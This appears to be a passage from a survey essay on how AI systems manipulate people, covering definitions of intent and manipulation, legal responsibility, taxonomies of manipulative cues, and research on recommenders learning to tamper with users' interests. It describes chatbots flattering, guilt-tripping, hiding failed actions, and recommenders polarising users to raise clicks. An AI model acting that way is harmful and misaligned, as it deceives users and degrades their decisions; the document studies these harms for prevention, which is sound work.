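| Ashton, basic version | Possibly intended, if it predicted even a small chance that she would stay | Intended if it predicts how long she will stay, but not if it has only learned which posts to show |
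| Kenton's adaptation test | Not intended, since the draw would be the same if anger drove users away | Intended if it would drop such posts once they drove users away |
| Ward and colleagues | Probably not intended, since nothing about the draw depended on her staying | Intended, since another post would do as well if she were staying anyway |

Ashton's four conditions may include the random recommender because none of them concerns why the system acted. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's conditions have a related problem. If the draw had landed on the post with the highest expected minutes, the action would count as intended under their definition, even though it was chosen at random. Their framework assumes an agent that always does what it expects to be best, and an exploring recommender doesn't. The recommender explores because doing so raises its reward in the long run, so the practice of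 exploring has a purpose even though this choice of post had none.

Definitions of manipulation also disagree about whether it requires foresight. Some reinforcement learning systems are "model-free", meaning they learn what to do without explicitly predicting what will happen. Ashton notes that such systems have mastered games at superhuman levels. A model-free recommender could steer Maya very effectively and still fail the foresight condition. It could pass Kenton's test if retraining counts as adapting. But if the company stops training it, it may keep showing her enraging posts long after they stop working. It would then fail Kenton's test, even though it treats her exactly as it did the day before training stopped.

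A more serious difficulty is that a system can intend to keep someone online without manipulating them. In Ward and colleagues' model of a recommender, each user prefers either comedy or drama, and watches any video that matches that preference or is addictive. The recommender can earn the maximum reward either by matching users' tastes or by showing them addictive videos, and in both cases it intends them to watch. Showing addictive videos is manipulative only because of the method, so in Maya's case we need to know whether the recommender intended to make her *angry*.

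That depends on how the post works. Perhaps anger itself keeps her online, and once angry she would stay even if shown recipes. If the recommender's model includes this, then on Ward and colleagues' definition it intends to make her angry as a means of keeping her there. But the long argument under the post may be what holds her attention, with anger as a by-product. Ward and colleagues would then call the anger unintended, whereas a lawyer could call it obliquely intended if the recommender "knew" that it was virtually certain. A recommender that tracks only minutes has no information about anger. If the law relied on such definitions, a company could reduce the intentions attributed to its system by having it measure less.

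### Finding the intent of a real system

To apply most of these definitions, we need to know the system's model of the world and its objective. A trial judge once reminded an English jury that they could not open a man's head to see what he had intended. Ashton suggests that intent may be easier to establish in algorithms, because people with access can inspect them. This is true of a program that stores a forecast such as "enraging post: 40 minutes". A language model has no such list of forecasts, and researchers can read only fragments of what it has learned. For example, one group found that a language model trained only on transcripts of a board game had learned to represent the state of the board. Carroll and colleagues add that a system may use different concepts from humans, so people inspecting it might not recognize a plan to change someone's mind.

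A system's objective may also differ from what its developers rewarded in training. In the video game CoinRun, the player collects a coin, normally at the right-hand end of the level. Researchers trained a system on the game and then moved the coin. The system ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level, even when they placed the coin directly in front of it. Another system, trained with coins in many places, went for the coin.

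Ward and colleagues use CoinRun to illustrate a purely behavioural version of their definition, which tests whether a system changes what it does when an outcome is guaranteed. The first system didn't change course when the coin was freely available, so it had not been running to get the coin. They prove that this test agrees with their original definition if the system always does what is best for its objective, even when its circumstances change, and changes its behaviour only when that strictly improves the result. Real systems meet these conditions only approximately.

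The researchers also tried the test on GPT-4, a language model OpenAI released in 2023. They instructed it to get a user to say "banana", and it hinted at a long yellow fruit. It stopped hinting when the user mentioned a banana unprompted, but continued when the user mentioned an apple. So by this test, GPT-4 intended the user to say "banana" but not "apple".

Another example shows how the test can mislead. A user asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making the explosive C-4, and it did. When the user added that they already knew how to make C-4, it refused. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that it may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named C-4, or that the mention of C-4 made it give more weight to avoiding harm. The test can't distinguish these explanations,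 because telling a language model that an outcome is guaranteed also gives it new information. These few demonstrations do not show how often the test goes wrong.

The same method could work on Maya's recommender. A tester could simulate a version of Maya who always stays for 40 minutes and see whether the enraging posts stop. But the tester would need access to the recommender and permission to experiment on it.

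### Who is responsible?

Carroll and colleagues explicitly deny that calling a system a manipulator excuses its makers. Pepp and colleagues think the label helps assign responsibility correctly, because we can then ask whether the company took enough care before releasing a potential manipulator, rather than what particular engineers intended.

Criminal law has more trouble with such cases. An owner who intends an algorithm to commit a crime is guilty, just as if they had used any other tool. But if the algorithm learned the behaviour by itself, Ashton warns, there may be nobody criminally responsible. Prosecutors cannot treat the owner as an accessory, because an accessory must assist a crime and the law does not recognise an algorithm as able to commit one. Ashton hopes that an accepted definition of algorithmic intent would at least make it harder for owners to plead ignorance, since courts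 sometimes treat deliberate blindness to a fact as knowledge of it.

Blame does not always require intent, however. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner measure how blameworthy an action is by how much more likely it made a bad outcome than an alternative would have, with a reduction if the alternative was costly:

blame = (difference in probability) × (*N* − extra cost of the alternative) / *N*

*N* sets how much cost matters as an excuse, and the final score uses the alternative that gives the most blame. Suppose that rewarding minutes online gives Maya a 30% chance of a wretched evening, and that rewarding her own ratings would give her a 10% chance. If *N* is 100 and the switch would cost the company 25 on the same scale, its blameworthiness is 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.15. Honestly believing that both probabilities were zero would not excuse the company. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner argue that a doctor who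 prescribes a drug without reading the warnings should be judged by the probabilities he would have known if he had read them.

In *Manipulation and the AI Act*, Krook (2025) notes that Meta spent thousands of hours testing its celebrity chatbots for bad behaviour before launching them in 2023, and treats this as a sign that large companies can foresee problems with such products.

Another option is to attribute people's intentions or foresight to the system. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) argue that intent in law has always been a tool for allocating responsibility more than a description of someone's mental state. An American court enforced the sale of a farm although the seller said he had been joking, because his words and conduct had looked serious. Courts convict corporations, which have no minds. American statutes also allow computer programs to form contracts that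 no human reviews, and the owner's decision to use the program for transactions supplies the missing intent. Gervais and Nay would similarly treat AI systems as agents without legal personhood, whose conduct the law attributes to identifiable people or firms.

This works well for contracts, which the owner did intend the program to make, but less well for manipulation that nobody planned. The company behind the trained recommender intended people to stay online, and attributing that intention to the recommender does not mean it intended to enrage Maya. Attributing *foresight* is more promising. If the company knew, or should have known, that anger kept people online, a court could treat the recommender as having foreseen it too, which would satisfy Ashton's third condition even for a model-free system. This would be a legal fiction and would not describe how the recommender works.

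The legal scholars Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, whom Gervais and Nay cite, describe AI programs as risky agents without intentions. They point out that the law can ascribe intentions to such agents and can also require the people responsible for them to take reasonable care. Under that standard, the owner of the random recommender could also be liable if a careful company would have excluded such posts from the random selection.

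## Which kinds of influence by AI systems count as manipulation?

Researchers need a definition of manipulation to count manipulative replies, although a court can ask whether a company took reasonable care without an exact one. Since 2021, several groups have written definitions for AI systems.

### A definition for language agents

Kenton and colleagues call a language agent's message manipulative if:

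- the person registers something from the agent;
- the person responds in a way that benefits the agent; and
- the person responds this way because the message bypassed their rational deliberation, gave them a faulty mental state, or put them under pressure by attaching a cost to refusal.

The last condition is met if the influence fits any one of the three families of philosophical definition, because no single family covers every case. Suppose a shopping assistant earns reward for sales and tells a customer that her friends must be tired of seeing her old coat. She feels ashamed and buys a new one. The sale benefits the assistant, and if she had no reason for shame, she bought the coat because of a faulty mental state. The assistant could also pressure her, for example by refusing to keep talking unless she buys something.

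"Benefit" here means a higher reward or a lower loss. Accounts of human manipulation don't usually require that the manipulator benefit, since it is often unclear what benefits a person, but developers usually know what they trained a system to maximise. Kenton and colleagues include this condition to separate manipulation from error. A chatbot may frighten someone with a false claim about mushrooms for many reasons, including chance, and developers will never eliminate all such mistakes. But they control the reward, so they can address influence that raises it.

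The definition covers influence even if it is unintended or leaves the person no worse off, so it is broad, as Kenton and colleagues admit. A joke or a plot twist, for example, may work by briefly making the audience believe something false. If a chatbot's reward is its users' ratings, and a user cries at its story about a lost dog and gives it five stars, the story arguably meets every condition. Kenton and colleagues suggest that some of these cases might not count if the agent makes clear that it is offering entertainment. Otherwise they accept the breadth because, for safety purposes, they would rather know about all such influence, even when it helps.

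Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, thinks a definition this broad has a drawback, because a definition made of alternatives can inherit the false positives of each one. For instance, people believe most of what a trusted source tells them without consciously deliberating, and that is rarely manipulation. The kinds of manipulation it covers also need different remedies. A disclaimer may help against hidden influence but do nothing about a guilt trip, so a developer who wants to build a "non-manipulative" assistant still has to ask which kind of manipulation to prevent.

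The definition may also be too narrow. A model that learned guilt trips from novels may use one on a user even when the user's response brings it no reward. Carroll and colleagues point out that examining the objective alone will not reveal this problem, because it comes from the training data. A strict reading of the benefit condition would class such a guilt trip as an error rather than manipulation, even though the user would feel just as guilty.

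### Incentives, intent, covertness and harm

Carroll and colleagues describe four axes along which definitions of manipulation vary: whether the system has an incentive to influence people, whether it intends to, how covert the influence is, and whether the influence does harm. They do not settle on one definition. The strictest would require incentive, intent, covertness, and harm.

Incentives matter because they probably explain a good part of the manipulation that systems learn, and because developers can change them. But a system can have an incentive to manipulate and never act on it, or manipulate someone without having one. Carroll and colleagues give the extreme example of an untrained system, with its settings still random, that behaves in a highly manipulative way by an enormous fluke. The victim would be no better off because the behaviour was accidental. Incentives therefore seem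 more like a common cause of manipulation than part of its definition.

A definition of manipulation that leaves out intent will include accidents, such as the enraging post shown by the random recommender. Including intent requires a way to measure it, but the available tests disagree, as they did about Maya, and there is no agreement on how much intent is enough. Some researchers have proposed treating all intentional influence on people as manipulative, which avoids any argument about harm. But many systems are useful only because they influence people, and this definition would count a program that teaches mathematics as manipulative.

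*Covertness* is the degree to which a person is unaware of how a system is trying to change them. People cannot consent to an influence they don't know about, and they may fail to resist it. Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably has to be covert. In their view, someone who knows about an influence has been persuaded if they accept it and coerced if they don't.

A definition that requires manipulation to be hidden excludes cases like that of the employee who openly tempted a recovering alcoholic to drink. Klenk also objects on moral grounds that if influence stops counting as manipulation once the victim notices it, the obvious remedy is to tell victims to be more alert, when it might be better to regulate the manipulator.

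It is also unclear what has to be hidden for influence to count as covert. A chatbot's user may not know its aim, the psychological effect it relies on, how developers trained it, or even that it is a machine. If people must know how a text was produced, all unlabelled AI text is manipulative. But many feeds are not covert if users only need to know that the feed is designed to hold their attention.

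The simplest way to measure covertness is to ask people what they think a system is doing to them. Their answers may be wrong, and researchers may have nothing reliable to compare them with, because designers do not fully understand these systems either. Survey respondents also tend to agree with whatever a question suggests, so asking "did the app try to make you angrier?" will produce some extra yeses. Researchers could instead test how well people can predict what a system will do, on the theory that people who understand a system are harder to influence covertly. But few people can predict a large recommender's behavior well, so nearly every platform would count as covert.

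People can also be partly aware that they are being manipulated. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, built an interface that labels manipulative tactics while people chat with a language model. One participant in an early trial had sensed that "it was trying to push me, but I didn't know how", and said the labels made this more apparent. In the main experiment, people who saw the labels shifted their beliefs 78% less towards the model's hidden objective. This suggests that manipulation works better when it is covert, although the interface also explained the harm the hidden objective could do, which may account for part of the difference.

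### Harm compared with what?

Harm is difficult to use as a criterion for manipulation, though it seems an obvious one because we study manipulation mostly to prevent harmful kinds. Some apparent manipulation helps people, and it is often hard to say whether a change in someone is harmful. Under one definition that Carroll and colleagues discuss, an action harms a person overall if and only if she would have been better off on balance without it. To apply this definition, we have to know what would have happened otherwise.

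Suppose we could score how extreme a reader's politics are from 0 to 10, and she goes from 3 to 5 after a year with a news app that recommends stories. People change in a year anyway, and learning about the news is supposed to change them, so some researchers try to estimate the "natural shift", meaning how she would have changed without the recommender. If she would have reached 4 on a feed that showed the newest stories first and 6 on a rival's app, then the recommender made her one point more extreme than the feed would have and one point less extreme than the rival's app would have.

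Researchers cannot determine from the data which comparison is right. A natural shift is also not necessarily a good one, since some people would drift towards extreme views without a recommender. Another proposal is for designers to name the "delicate" parts of a person's state, such as beliefs and moods, and give the system no incentive to change them. Somebody still has to decide which parts count as delicate, and that decision will be controversial for political beliefs.

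*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) avoids some of these difficulties by separating *outcome harm*, the damage done by what a person comes to believe or do, from *process harm*, the wrong done by the method of persuasion itself. A chatbot that persuades people to count calories may help one user reach a healthy weight and endanger another who is already underweight. The developer can't know in advance which of them will use the chatbot, but can check whether it relies on shame or false claims.

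*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) says that manipulation always causes process harm, even if it fails to change anyone's mind. Process harm comes from the way a person is influenced, not from the outcome. On this view, rational persuasion causes no process harm, though it can still end badly. For example, someone who hears excellent reasons for eating better may go on to develop an eating disorder. Process harm is less useful as a test for manipulation, because we would have to decide that an influence was manipulative before we could say that it had done this kind of harm.

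### A list of manipulative methods

El-Sayed and colleagues define a manipulative output, which is easier to examine than a manipulative system. An output is manipulative if it is likely to change or reinforce what users believe, prefer or do by exploiting cognitive biases and mental shortcuts or by misrepresenting information, in a way likely to degrade their decision-making. The definition does not mention motives or rewards. Unlike Kenton and colleagues' definition, it doesn't require anyone to have responded to the output, so a developer can apply it before release.

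They then sort the methods of AI persuasion into six groups, which they call mechanisms, and rank these by their risk of process harm.

| Mechanism | Examples | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Deception and lack of transparency | Claiming to be human, faking expertise | Higher |
| Manipulative strategies | Threats, scapegoating, making people doubt their own memory | Higher |
| Anthropomorphism (seeming human) | Using a human name, simulating feelings | Intermediate |
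| Trust and rapport | Flattery, mirroring the user's mood | Intermediate |
| Alteration of the choice environment | Defaults, cherry-picked facts | Intermediate |
| Personalisation | Remembering the user, adapting to their views | Lower |

Personalisation ranks last because legitimate persuasion is also tailored to its audience. There is nothing wrong with recommending a train for its speed to someone in a hurry and for its lower emissions to someone worried about the climate. But personalisation can make the other mechanisms more effective, as when a system sends frightening messages to anxious people. El-Sayed and colleagues say the ranking is inexact and use it only to decide which mechanisms developers should tackle first.

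For their experiments, Akbulut and colleagues drew eight cues from this work. They had asked experts in psychology, sociology, political science and economics which cues most threatened people's ability to deliberate. A chatbot arguing for a new railway line might use them like this:

- **Guilt:** "If you don't sign the petition, you are abandoning those villages."
- **Fear**, through exaggerated or invented dangers: "Without this line the whole region will collapse."
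- **Othering and maligning:** "The only people against it are selfish landowners."
- **Doubt about one's surroundings:** "You can't believe your local paper, or your neighbours."
- **Doubt about one's own perception:** "You're misremembering how bad the traffic was."
- **False promises:** "Your house will double in value."
- **Social pressure:** "Everyone your age supports it, and they'll wonder why you don't."
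- **False urgency:** "You have to decide tonight", when there is no deadline.

A low count does not show that a model is harmless. A model can avoid all eight cues and still manipulate people through flattery, cherry-picking or claiming to be human, which are in the earlier taxonomy but are not separate cues.

The cues are also hard to recognise in borderline cases. Akbulut and colleagues used a language model to label replies. It matched experts about 95% of the time on clear examples, but matched ordinary raters only 57% of the time on a harder set. When experts labelled a few of these harder replies, their agreement was −0.05 with the ordinary raters and 0.15 with the model, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The hard set consisted of replies that an earlier version of the model had flagged, so agreement on ordinary conversation is probably better.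 But Klenk had predicted this kind of difficulty. "You promised to give it to me!" can be a guilt trip or a fair reminder, and the words alone don't show which.

Other lists classify manipulation differently. *CogManip* (2026) lists 15 strategies in three groups: distorting information, exploiting emotions, and strategic moves such as pretending to give way so that the user relaxes. Under the taxonomy in *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), one first decides whether an influence is manipulative and only then whether it is wrong. Its signs of manipulation include a hidden aim, exploiting a weakness and tailoring the influence to one person, but an influence can count as manipulative without all of them. This is close to Cohen's view that manipulation is a cluster concept.

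### Eight cases

The table applies the four axes to eight cases. "Intent" means functional intent, that is, whether the system chose the influence for its effect. The scores are judgements, and several would change with the details of the case.

| Case | Incentive | Intent | Covertness | Harm | Manipulation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A feed ranks clickbait first | Yes, if clicks count | Yes, to get the click | Low | Small | Disputed |
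| A feed makes a user addicted | Yes, if long-term use counts | Yes, if it plans ahead | High | Large | Clear |
| A chatbot flatters a weak business plan | Yes, if ratings count | Uncertain | Partial | Depends on what the user does next | Disputed |
| A companion bot pleads when the user says goodbye | Yes, if time spent counts | Uncertain | Low for the plea, high for its purpose | Guilt and lost time | Clear, unless manipulation must be hidden |
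| A chatbot gives a one-sided but true answer | Depends on its reward | Uncertain | High if the user expects balance | A less informed choice | Disputed |
| A chatbot hides that an action failed | Yes, if apparent success counts | Uncertain | High | The user relies on a false belief | Clearly deception |
| A maths tutor shapes a pupil's motivation | Yes, if learning counts | Yes | Partial | Probably none | Turns on consent |
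| A health assistant shames a user who asked to be pushed | Yes, if meeting the goal counts | Yes | Low | Possibly shame | Turns on consent |

The addictive feed is the easiest case. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a system that plans many steps ahead and might lead a user into a long video series by exploiting the sunk cost fallacy. The user keeps watching because of the hours already invested, rather than out of real interest, and does not see the strategy that connects the videos.

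A companion bot that pleads with users to stay is nearly as clear a case, although the pleading is open. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) found six manipulative tactics among 1,200 replies that companion apps gave when an AI model posing as a user said goodbye. Some replies implied that leaving would hurt the bot, and others ignored the goodbye. A definition that requires manipulation to be covert might exclude a reply like "please don't leave me", while Kenton and colleagues' definition includes it if the user stays because of guilt or pressure. El-Sayed and colleagues hold that AI systems have no emotions or bonds with people, so a bot that openly acts hurt still risks deceiving the user about what leaving will do.

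Clickbait is a milder case, since many readers recognise it and click anyway, and they usually lose less than a minute. Whether it is manipulative seems to depend on the headline. If the headline leads readers to expect more than the article contains, they click because of a false expectation, which counts as a faulty mental state. If the headline is lurid but accurate, the case for calling it manipulation is weaker.

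One way to test a chatbot for flattery is to show it a good business plan and a bad one. This is more practical than applying the usual definition of flattery, insincere praise, because it is hard to say what sincerity would be in a chatbot. If the chatbot praises both plans equally, the user can't learn anything about a plan from its praise, and a user who invests their savings because of that praise has been badly misled. By Klenk's indifference test, this is manipulation if the chatbot praises plans because praise earns good ratings, but a mistake if it simply overestimated the plan.

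Whether a one-sided answer is misleading depends on what the user asked. If a chatbot gives six true arguments for a proposed railway and none against, that is a reasonable answer to "what is the case for the railway?" but a misleading one to "should I support the railway?" El-Sayed and colleagues classify cherry-picking as altering the choice environment, because it draws attention away from facts that may matter more. Every answer leaves something out, though, so we also need to know why the chatbot left out the arguments against the railway. It might have been keeping the answer short, or it might have learned that users prefer answers without complications.

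In the case of the failed action, a user asks a chatbot to cancel a gym membership, and the chatbot doesn't mention that the cancellation failed. Kenton and colleagues would call this silence deceptive if the user wrongly concludes that the membership is over and responds in a way that benefits the chatbot, such as by giving it a good rating, whether or not the chatbot intended this. They adapt their definition of deception from biologists who study animal signals. The biologists left out withheld signals, partly because most of the animal signalling they study involves no expectation of cooperation, but Kenton and colleagues include them because people expect an AI system to cooperate. Carroll and colleagues would also call the deceptive silence manipulation, since they treat all deception as manipulation. Cohen might not, because the user's judgement works normally on false information.

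### What consent changes

The maths tutor scores much the same as the addictive feed on incentive and intent. Carroll and colleagues mention systems that use reinforcement learning to decide the order of exercises. Such a system has an incentive to change what pupils believe, and it must act on that incentive to be useful. Suppose it gives a pupil an easier problem after two failures so that she feels able to carry on. This seems acceptable if she (or a parent, if she is young) has agreed to be taught this way, and if what she comes to believe about her ability is true. Inflating her marks to keep her practising would be different, because agreeing to learn mathematics doesn't include agreeing to be misled about how well she is doing.

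Klenk's imagined health assistant is harder to classify. It looks through a user's purchases and says, "You should be ashamed of yourself for ordering that meal". Many people want some pushing, and El-Sayed and colleagues note the demand for persuasive techniques in weight management and coaching. They add that a human fitness coach may combine sound evidence about exercise with body shaming, so one conversation can contain both rational persuasion and manipulation.

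If the user asked to be shamed, Carroll and colleagues' account implies that the assistant is persuading rather than manipulating, because the user knows about the influence and accepts it. On Klenk's account, the assistant could still be manipulating the user, since it may use shame only because shame works. Consent might then make the manipulation permissible, but Klenk leaves this open. *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) holds that a process that bypasses reasoning or consent is ethically problematic even if its goal is desirable.

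Whether influence counts as manipulation depends largely on what the user agreed to. Someone who wants to lose weight has agreed to that goal, and perhaps to reminders, but not necessarily to insults. Carroll and colleagues suggest asking people in advance how they want a system to affect them (for instance, how much time they would like to spend on Facebook next month) and asking afterwards whether they approve of the change.

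Users' approval afterwards is weaker evidence, because the system may have caused it. Klenk imagines an AI system that convinces its users that covert influence is a legitimate form of persuasion. We would learn very little if those users later said that nobody had manipulated them. Advance consent avoids this problem, but it covers only what the user could foresee. A user who asks an assistant in January to push them to exercise has not agreed to every method the assistant finds effective by June.

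## How can training reward a system for changing people?

Training can reward a system for changing people even if nobody intends it to, as in the case of the news app. Several research groups have studied when this happens, using mathematical proofs and small simulations. Because the researchers chose how their simulated users would react, their results can show that a training method rewards a system for changing people, but not that any deployed system has learned to do it.

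### Hidden incentives

Developers often assume that a system's behaviour does not affect the data it will receive later. Krueger and colleagues studied what happens when this assumption is false. They use the term *auto-induced distributional shift* for a change in a system's data that the system itself causes. A news recommender can cause such a shift by driving moderate readers away, which changes who its readers are (*covariate shift*), or by giving its readers a taste for fake news, which changes what a given reader likes (*concept shift*). When winter snow changes the data for a crash predictor trained in summer, the shift is not auto-induced, because the predictor did not cause the snow.

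Many systems would score better if they caused such a shift, yet never learn to do so. To describe this, Krueger and colleagues separate three properties of an incentive:

- It is *present* if the behaviour would improve the system's performance.
- It is *revealed* to a learner if the learner would come to behave that way more often than chance, given enough capacity and training. Otherwise it is *hidden*.
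- The learner *pursues* it if it actually behaves that way.

Suppose extremists' clicks are easier for a news app to predict than moderates' clicks. The app's recommender could then improve its accuracy by driving moderates away, which creates an incentive to do so. If training adjusts the recommender only according to how well it predicted the latest click, this incentive stays hidden, because losing a reader tomorrow doesn't improve today's prediction. A training method that compared several recommenders after a month might reveal it. The recommenders might still not drive moderates away, either because it is hard to learn which stories do that or because they improve more by getting better at predicting their current readers' clicks.

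Developers routinely hide incentives from the systems they train. For example, a system would do better on its final test if it had memorised the answers, so developers keep the test data out of training. Krueger and colleagues were more worried about incentives that developers do not know about. If a developer does not realise that some feature of the training method is hiding an incentive, they may remove that feature while making what looks like a harmless improvement.

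### How an outer loop changes what a system learns

The improvement they tested was *population-based training*, which automatically tunes a learning system. It trains many learners side by side and scores them at regular intervals. Each time, it replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20% and randomly varies settings such as learning speed. This selection is the outer loop, and the ordinary training that adjusts each learner from step to step is the inner loop. Because the outer loop copies everything a learner has learned as well as its settings, it can spread a behaviour that ordinary training would have eliminated.

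Krueger and colleagues designed two simple tests in which a learner can do better by changing its own future data but is not supposed to. One tests *supervised learning* (training on examples with known answers). In each round, the learner guesses two random numbers, and its loss is the squared error of its guesses. Both numbers are zero on average, so zero is the best guess for each. But if the learner guesses above 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero in the next round.

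Suppose that both numbers normally have a variance of 1. A learner that always guesses zero then has an average loss of 1 on each number, or 2 per round. A learner that always guesses just over 0.5 for the second number has an average loss of about 1.25 on it (1 + 0.5²), but no loss on the first number, which is now always zero. Changing the data therefore reduces the total loss per round from 2 to 1.25. But the guess of 0.5 raises the loss by 0.25 in the round when it is made, and the benefit comes a round later. Ordinary training responds to the current loss, so it pushes the guess back towards zero.

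Learners with ordinary training almost always passed the test, but many with population-based training failed it, especially when the population was large and the outer loop acted often. Both groups were trained to reduce the same loss. The outer loop, however, copied whichever learners had low losses at the end of an interval, and a learner could get a low loss then by making the first number predictable earlier.

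The test of reinforcement learning is a version of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Here the learner plays against its own previous move, and gets these rewards:

| | Cooperates now | Defects now |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated last round | 0 | ½ |
| Defected last round | −1 | −½ |

Defecting gains half a point now and loses a whole point in the next round, so a learner that always cooperates gets 0 per round and one that always defects gets −½. But Krueger and colleagues set the optimisation horizon to one step, so the learner was supposed to defect. A learner that cooperates fails the test because it gives up reward now to improve its situation later, as a recommender would if it gave up clicks today to change a reader's tastes.

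Ordinary training produced learners that defected. With population-based training and a large enough population, many learners cooperated instead, even when the outer loop scored them on a single round. This can happen because a learner's score for one round also depends on what it did before, as an example adapted from Krueger and colleagues shows. One of five cooperating learners switches to defecting and gets ½, so the outer loop copies it over another learner. From the next round on, the defector plays against its own earlier defection and gets −½. The copy starts getting −½ a round later. The cooperators still get 0, which is now the best score, so the outer loop begins to copy them over the defectors.

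Some learners failed without any outer loop. Krueger and colleagues trained 30 learners with *Q-learning*, a method that estimates how much reward each action brings, and again set the horizon to one step. Ten ended up cooperating most of the time. If a learner mostly cooperates after cooperating and defects after defecting, its experience makes cooperation look better than it is. Without specially chosen starting conditions, every learner defected. Still, a developer who sets a one-step horizon cannot assume that the system will behave as if the future did not matter.

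### A simulated news service

These tests contain no people, so Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step a user visits, the recommender puts one article at the top, and the user clicks on something. Two built-in rules determine how users change. The more a user likes the top article, the more likely users of the same type are to come back. Users of that type also become more interested in whatever type of article was at the top.

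The recommender was a small neural network that learned to predict clicks. Adding population-based training made its predictions accurate sooner. It also made the mix of users and their interests change faster, and users' interests ended up further from where they began. After a few hundred steps there was often only one type of user left.

Some of this could have been a by-product of better predictions, so Krueger and colleagues also compared recommenders of equal accuracy. Population-based training caused more change than ordinary training when recommenders were more than 60% accurate, but less change when accuracy was lower. They took this to mean that only fairly capable recommenders could exploit the incentive.

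The experiment shows that the choice of training method can increase how much users change while the measure of success stays the same. It does not show that recommendations change people, because the experiment's rules guaranteed that they would. The result also depended on the settings. It held when the ten types of user were about equally common at the start, and when users' loyalty changed faster than their interests.

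In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) ran the same simulation and found that users' interests shifted somewhat even when recommendations were random, because users came to like whatever they saw. Accurate recommendations shifted interests faster because they kept showing users the same topics. So a narrowing of people's tastes on a real platform would not by itself show that training rewarded the system for narrowing them.

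### Tracing an incentive in a diagram

Researchers can also look for incentives before anyone trains a system, by drawing a *causal influence diagram*. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, define this as a set of nodes joined by arrows that never form a loop. There are three types of node:

- **Decision nodes**, drawn as squares, stand for what the system chooses.
- **Utility nodes**, drawn as diamonds, stand for what its training maximises.
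- **Structure nodes**, drawn as circles, stand for everything else that matters.

An arrow from one node to another means that the first directly affects the second. An arrow into a decision node means that the system has that information when it chooses.

In the diagram for a recommender, the decision is which posts to show and the utility is clicks. A reader's original opinions affect the system's model of those opinions, which informs the choice of posts. The original opinions also affect the reader's later opinions. Two routes lead from the posts to the clicks:

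- posts → clicks
- posts → the reader's later opinions → clicks

The designers want the recommender to get clicks by choosing posts that suit the reader rather than by changing the reader's opinions.

Everitt and colleagues say that there is an *instrumental control incentive* on a node if the system's decision affects its utility by way of that node. Write U for utility and X for the node, and let X*d* be the value that X would have taken if the system had made decision *d*. There is an incentive to control X if, for every optimal policy, some decision *d* gives

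E[U, with X set to X*d*] ≠ E[U],

where E means the expected value and everything else stays as it is under the optimal policy.

Suppose, for example, that a recommender can show a reader an angry post or a calm one. The angry post makes the reader angry, and an angry reader clicks on it and its comments six times. The calm post leaves the reader calm and gets four clicks, so the angry post is the optimal choice. If the reader saw the angry post but stayed calm, they would click only three times. The angry post gets three more clicks by making the reader angry, so there is an incentive to control the reader's mood.

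If the angry post got six clicks whatever the reader's mood, there would be no such incentive, but the recommender would still show the post and the reader would still get angry. The same distinction applies to Maya, whose anger might have been a means of keeping her online or only a by-product.

Everitt and colleagues prove that, in a diagram with a single decision, there can be an incentive to control a node if and only if a path of arrows leads from the decision through that node to a utility node. The reader's later opinions lie on such a path, but the original opinions do not, because today's posts cannot change them. Everitt and colleagues suggest that a recommender might exploit this path, for example, by showing posts that stir up strong emotions, which could raise the click rate because emotional users may be easier to predict.

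This rule is most useful for ruling incentives out. There can be no control incentive without a path, whatever the numbers are, but a path shows only that an incentive is possible. The incentive may still be absent or too weak to matter, and we can't judge its strength from the diagram alone. Drawing the diagram also requires knowing what affects what. Designers know how their own system counts reward, but they may know much less about whether a week of angry posts changes anyone's opinions.

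A control incentive also differs from an intention. Ward and colleagues point out that intention concerns an agent's reasons for choosing its policy, whereas a control incentive concerns what the best possible policies would gain or lose from controlling something. A poorly trained recommender may therefore have an incentive to change its readers but no intention of doing so.

### User tampering

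In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) applied these diagrams to recommenders that use reinforcement learning. Such a system typically records what users have clicked on and uses that record to choose its next recommendation. A simple diagram would contain only the record, the recommendations and the reward.

Kasirzadeh and Evans use two students to show what this leaves out. Alice and Bob have each clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, while Bob clicked because his friends were in the photos. The system has identical records for them, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics. The diagram therefore needs another node for what users are actually interested in. What people read may change their interests, and their interests affect what they click on later,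 so the diagram now contains a path that the designers did not want:

recommendation → the user's interests → later clicks → reward

The designers cannot remove this path by deleting clicks from the record, because the system would then have no way to learn which recommendations succeed.

Kasirzadeh and Evans call it *user tampering* when a system raises its long-term reward by changing its users. For example, the system may make a user more likely to click. It doesn't interfere with how reward is counted, so each click is worth the same as before.

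They distinguish between tampering that a system could learn and tampering that it carries out. Tampering is *learnable* if the system can raise its expected reward by changing users' interests. A system *exploits* tampering if, in some situation, its recommendation differs from the one the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on users' interests. The second definition is clear but hard to apply outside a simulation, because nobody can train a real recommender on people whose interests never respond to what it recommends.

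In Kasirzadeh and Evans's own simulation, a system recommends 30 posts to a user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. Users who see posts from the opposing side become more attached to their own side. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this rule on studies of social media, though they call their version greatly simplified. The five simulated users range from strongly left-wing to strongly right-wing. The most left-wing user begins with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing post and a 10% chance of clicking on any other. No user's chance of clicking can rise above 75%.

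They trained the system with Q-learning and ran it 10,000 times with each user. It learned to tamper with every user except the centrist. With left-wing users it spent roughly the first quarter of its recommendations testing their reactions to left-wing and centrist posts. In the second quarter it mostly showed them right-wing posts, which they rarely clicked on but which made them more partisan. It could then get more clicks with left-wing posts.

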